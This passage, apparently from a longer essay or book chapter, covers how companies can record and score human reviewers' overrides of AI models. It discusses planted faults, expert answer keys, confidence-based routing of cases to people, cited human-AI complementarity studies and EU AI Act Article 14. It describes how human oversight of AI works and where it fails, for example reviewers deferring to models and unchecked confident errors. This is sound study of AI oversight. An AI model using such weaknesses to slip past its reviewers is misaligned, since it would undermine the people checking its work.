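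A retailer could run the full test more easily. The car parts company already knew, from its randomly chosen stores, that overrides made money on growing products and lost money on mature ones. It could show those results to a random half of its merchants and then repeat the experiment. If the feedback taught them when to trust themselves, they would override less for mature products and just as often for growing ones. The company could check whether the remaining overrides still made money by comparing results with the stores where the tool's decisions were final.

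## People who review AI models

A retailer can check a merchant's overrides by comparing stores, but people who review an AI model's work rarely have such a comparison. Some rate the model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train or test it. Others check the model's code before it goes into a product, or decide whether to approve actions the model proposes, such as deleting files or paying an invoice. These reviewers override the model by marking its answer wrong, rejecting its code or refusing its action.

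Keeping an override record for people who review AI models requires someone to establish whether the reviewer or the model was right. This gets harder as models surpass the knowledge of the people making that judgment.

### Where the right answers come from

If a reviewer approves a code change and it crashes the product a week later, the company learns that the approval was a mistake. Rejected code is never released, so no later failure can prove the reviewer right, just as a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The company can, however, run the rejected change in an isolated copy of its system and see what happens. This works less well for an action such as sending an email, whose effects depend on how other people respond. If approved code causes no trouble, that is only weak evidence that it was sound, since a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

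Software tests produce results within minutes, but they cover only what somebody thought to check. A reviewer who rejects a change for a reason the tests don't cover will look wrong when every test passes. If the model wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

An expert can also re-examine disputed cases, as assessors did with prescribing alerts. The trouble starts when the expert makes more mistakes than the model. Suppose that every case has a yes-or-no answer, that the model is right in a share $m$ of cases and the expert's answer key in a share $k$, and that they make their mistakes independently. The model will seem to be wrong whenever it disagrees with the key. The share of these apparent errors that are really errors in the key is

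$$\frac{m(1-k)}{m(1-k)+(1-m)k}$$

With a key that is 94% right, that share is 36% for a model that is 90% right and 76% for one that is 98% right.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had this problem with a database of true and false statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, disagreed with the database on 13.6% of statements when it could search the web. The researchers rechecked 20 of these disagreements and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database. They had questioned only six answers in an ordinary sample of 50 statements.

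A reviewer who shares a misconception with the expert judging the overrides will get credit for overriding a model that was right. An expert who is unsure may also look up the answer with the same model, and reviewers will then learn from the record to defer to the model, however good their own judgment is. One partial safeguard is to give the expert both sides' reasons without saying which came from the model, and to leave out cases the expert can't settle.

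The last source is known-answer cases, which have an established right answer and which the company mixes in with real work. These are harder to make than they sound. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to write questions that are easy for people and that AI models sometimes get wrong. They began with 315 sets of closely related questions and dropped 64 because at least two of four people failed the first question in the set. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 sets for problems such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer. A company writing difficult legal or security questions should expect more of these problems.

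Planted cases can also give reviewers the wrong idea of what to look for, because they contain the kinds of error that somebody has already found. Reviewers who recognize planted cases may be more careful with them than with real ones. Planted cases also make the model look worse than it is if they contain more errors than real cases do.

### One design, step by step

Suppose a company has an AI model check every proposed code change, and a person decides whether to accept it. Consider only the changes that the model passes as sound, so that an override is always a rejection. (The figures in this example are invented.)

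In a random fifth of these cases, the reviewer reads the change and records a verdict, their confidence in it and the type of change before seeing the model's verdict and making a final decision. The company also plants faulty changes that the model wrongly passed. It asks for a first verdict on those as well, so that reviewers can't identify them by the request.

The planted faults are necessary because a good model makes few errors. If 2% of the database changes it passes are faulty, 500 real changes it passes will contain about 10 faults. The company will have a first verdict on only about two of those, which is too few to learn how the reviewer handles the model's mistakes.

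Suppose a reviewer checks changes to page layout that contain 20 planted faults. The reviewer spots 16 of them at first, but accepts six of those 16 after reading the model's wrong verdicts. The reviewer's RSR (the share of correct first judgments that survive wrong advice) is 10/16, or 63%. An ordinary override record would show 10 overrides, all of them right, and omit the six correct judgments that the reviewer gave up.

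The planted faults alone can't show how often the reviewer's objections are right in real work, where most changes are sound. Let $e$ be the share of real changes passed by the model that are faulty, $h$ the share of faulty changes that the reviewer objects to at first, and $f$ the share of sound changes that the reviewer objects to at first. When the reviewer and the model disagree in real work, the reviewer is right with probability

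$$\frac{eh}{eh+(1-e)f}$$

The table applies this to two types of change and two model versions. The second-to-last column gives the result for a set of planted cases in which half of the changes are faulty.

| Type of change and model version | Faulty ($e$) | Faults caught ($h$) | False objections ($f$) | Reviewer right, planted cases | Reviewer right, real cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
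| Page layout, old version | 10% | 80% | 5% | 94% | 64% |
| Page layout, new version | 4% | 80% | 5% | 94% | 40% |
| Database, old version | 2% | 50% | 5% | 91% | 17% |

With the old version, the reviewer should override the model on page layout but follow it on database changes, if both kinds of error are equally bad. A reviewer who saw only the results for planted cases would think their objections were nearly always right.

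Accepting a faulty change and holding up a sound one are usually not equally bad. If the first is four times as bad, a reviewer breaks even when only 20% of their objections are right. Objecting to page layouts is then worthwhile with both versions, while objecting to database changes still falls just short of breaking even.

If the reviewer objected to 10% of sound layout changes instead of 5%, the 64% in the first row would drop to 47%. The company should therefore estimate the rate of false objections from real cases, which are plentiful and mostly sound, rather than from a few planted ones. It also needs an expert to re-examine a random sample of the changes that the model passed, to estimate how many are faulty.

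The feedback to the reviewer can be short. For example: "About two in three of your objections to the current model are right on page layout, and about one in six on database changes. You dropped six of your 16 correct objections to faulty layouts after seeing the model's verdict." The first sentence helps the reviewer decide when to object, and the second shows that they give in too easily.

### Why records expire

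The reviewer's objections to page layouts went from mostly right to mostly wrong with the new version of the model, although the reviewer was as good as before. Each entry in the record therefore needs to include the model version, and the company has to notice when a supplier changes the model.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A reviewer who makes 10 overrides a month would take more than 19 months to reach the 194 needed to confirm a 60% success rate. If the doubling continued at that pace, the time horizon would grow about 40-fold in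 the meantime. The reviewer's success rate against the first model would then be a poor guide to their success rate against the last, although models wouldn't necessarily make 40 times fewer errors in the reviewer's cases.

Some of a reviewer's record can still be useful after the model is replaced. The reviewer made the first judgments without seeing the model's answer, so the company can rescore them against the new version, as a weather service can with old forecasts. The company should also retire planted cases that the new version gets right, so that reviewers don't keep practicing on errors that no longer occur.

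Some types of case may also go out of date more slowly than others. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on their 544 finished questions and attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, such as counting objects in a picture. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. A reviewer can recognize this type in advance, so it may make sense to check the answer more carefully when a model has had to read a chart or screenshot. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

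The 73% needs careful interpretation, though, because 58% of the questions had images, and Kelly and colleagues had picked questions that some model had failed. On those figures, a question with an image was at least about twice as likely to go wrong as one without, rather than nearly three times.

The result also doesn't mean that a person would have done better. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Individual people got 90.8% of the first questions in each set right, even though the researchers had kept only those that at least three out of four people could answer. But the best models weren't always consistent. On average, they answered all four questions in a set correctly four times each in only 86% of sets. A model that misreads a chart on one try may read it correctly on the next, so a reviewer shouldn't conclude much from one good override.

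People may also keep an advantage in judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The right answer is hard to establish for these tasks, so an override record will be least reliable where reviewers may have the most to add.

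### Letting software assign the cases

The main alternative to teaching reviewers when to trust themselves is to have software accept the model's answer when the model's confidence is high and send the remaining cases to a person. Fügener and colleagues' image classifier performed well in simulations of this approach.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea at Google DeepMind. People and an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those runs that reached the most common verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while a majority vote among people was right on 80.6%.

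But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on 60.5% and the people on 71.3%. Leaving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. (The researchers picked 62% because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly too high.)

They also tried helping people with the doubtful sentences. People who saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence did worse on the sentences it got wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations the AI had found raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who had this evidence.

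Agarwal and colleagues compared several arrangements in an experiment with 2,000 people, using the Wikipedia statements and GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The researchers counted the AI as confident when its estimate of the chance that a statement was true was below about a third or above about two-thirds.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
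| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's estimate and had the final say did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they didn't follow it enough when it was confident. After every statement, they saw the right answer beside the AI's estimate and their own. They again didn't learn from this feedback when to follow the AI, at least over 40 statements.

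The researchers also estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. These estimates depend on a statistical model of how people form beliefs, but they suggest that feedback should focus on the reviewer's own accuracy. However, an earlier study found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident, so the right feedback may depend on the reviewer.

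Leaving some cases to people helps less as the AI improves. With GPT-4o, the best policy leaves 45.5% of statements to people and is 2.3 points more accurate than GPT-4o alone. If people responded to GPT-5.6 Sol with web search as they did to GPT-4o, the best policy would leave them 13.9% of statements and be only 0.4 points more accurate than Sol alone.

On more varied tasks, assigning cases by confidence has improved accuracy very little. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on questions about subjects including science, long documents and deception. Accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. For 8.9% of the questions, people knew the answer and the AI didn't, but neither side's confidence identified those questions reliably enough.

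Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 3,957 questions that are closer to the work of people who oversee AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. A majority vote of three people was right and Anthropic's Sonnet model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always choosing correctly between the two would have raised accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, even the best rule for each combination for assigning questions to people or the model was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using only whichever of the two was more accurate.

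Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for a model, so people will have less to add on easier ones. Still, their results suggest that there are many type A cases (where a reviewer who disagrees with the model is usually right) and that these are as hard for software to find as for people.

They also found that people who received help from a model were less likely to be right where it was wrong. When people saw a list of the model's candidate answers, their majority vote was right on 20.6% of the questions the model had got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. The researchers didn't assign people to these conditions at random, so other differences may have contributed. Shi and colleagues propose testing whether people would correct more of the model's errors if they gave their own judgment before seeing any advice.

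### What assignment costs the reviewer

Where assignment works, it doesn't require anyone to learn anything, which is a strong argument for it at a company that wants the most right answers this month. But nobody checks the cases in which the model is confident, and some of those answers can be wrong. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that their AI made about 236 errors. About 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people, and the other 125, more than half, were among the sentences that the software accepted unchecked.

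Reviewers also lose practice on the cases they no longer see. Snellman had the same worry about weather forecasters who seldom changed the guidance. In a later round of the DeepMind experiment, people's unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Jain and colleagues credit practice, although the more accurate people may also have been more likely to keep taking part. By then, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were on their own. An assignment rule based on reviewers' first-round accuracy would also have been out of date.

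A company could also send reviewers a random 5% of the cases where the model is confident. In the DeepMind experiment, this would have added 82 sentences, containing about six errors. The sample would keep reviewers in practice and show whether the model's confidence was still a good guide to its accuracy, though reviewers would learn little from so few errors.

Assigning reviewers only some of the cases also takes away authority, since they can't overrule decisions they never see. A reviewer who sees 15% of the cases shouldn't be held responsible for the rest. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

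### Lessons about where the model fails

A company can teach reviewers where the model tends to fail before they have built up a record. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, describes software that looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, and people learn the descriptions through examples with feedback. The lessons made people more accurate at spotting traffic lights in pictures but not at answering multiple-choice questions.

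Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a simpler form of this information. They had 240 participants predict people's incomes or hand cases over to an AI. Some participants saw how accurate the AI was for different groups, such as people in a given occupation. Others saw how incomes were distributed within those groups, and others saw both. Seeing only the AI's accuracy made participants hand over more cases, and seeing only the incomes made them hand over fewer, but neither significantly improved the results. Only participants who saw both did significantly better. Knowing the model's strengths seems to help only if people can also judge how hard the case in front of them is.

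Lessons are based on many people's cases, so they can cover a type of error long before one reviewer's record could reveal it. But a lesson for everyone won't fit a reviewer who is unusually good at database changes, and, like a record, it goes out of date when the model changes. The two could work together, with lessons supplying the types of case and the reviewer's first judgments showing which types they handle better or worse than their colleagues.

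### Who sees the record

Managers will want to use these records to rank reviewers. Suppose 50 reviewers have each made 40 overrides, and all have a true success rate of 60%. By luck alone, the best record will be about 77% and the worst about 43%. A manager who rewarded the reviewer with the best record and retrained the one with the worst would be responding to luck, and the retrained reviewer would probably conclude that it is safer to agree with the model.

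Accurate rankings could do harm too. If managers rank by success rate, reviewers will rank highest by objecting only when they are certain, like the timid reviewer in the 1,000-case example. Ranking by good overrides minus bad ones would be fairer, but it still depends on who decides which overrides were good. If the expert tends to side with the model, a reviewer who is right when both are wrong will look like the worst on the team. Reviewers are then safer following the model, just as Snellman's forecasters were safer following the guidance.

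Scoring can also make the first judgments less reliable. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test asking people for a judgment before showing them the AI's, partly because people might then answer strategically. A reviewer who knows that a manager will read the first answers may guess the model's answer and enter that, or look up the model's answer in another window. The record would then show few disagreements, and the reviewer would appear to have nothing to add.

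It may be better to show different people different parts of the record. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who watch individual outputs as they appear, people who look for patterns across many outputs to fix the system, and people who enforce regulations and contracts. Reviewers in the first group need their own results by type of case. Those who maintain the model need everyone's overrides combined, because when many reviewers rightly override the model on the same type of case, it has a fault to repair. Neither group needs a ranking of reviewers. A company does need a way to deal with reviewers who approve everything without reading it, but it can find them much sooner by planting faults in the outputs than by ranking overrides.

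### What Article 14 asks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring, hiring and justice. The requirement is therefore more likely to cover the loan officers and hiring managers in earlier examples than the people who check a model's code.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

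An override record that includes reviewers' first judgments and planted faults would be a good way to meet Article 14's requirement about automation bias, because it would show reviewers how often they gave up a right answer. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to tell reviewers how their overrides turned out. It also mentions only the risk of relying on the system too much, though a reviewer who rejects good advice can do just as much damage.

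The article doesn't generally require a person to check every output, either. It requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and use, so it seems to allow automatic assignment. (For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.) A bank could thus give its loan officers a button to reverse any decision and a course on automation bias, and still rank them by how seldom they press the button. It is doubtful that those officers would have the authority that Article 26 requires.
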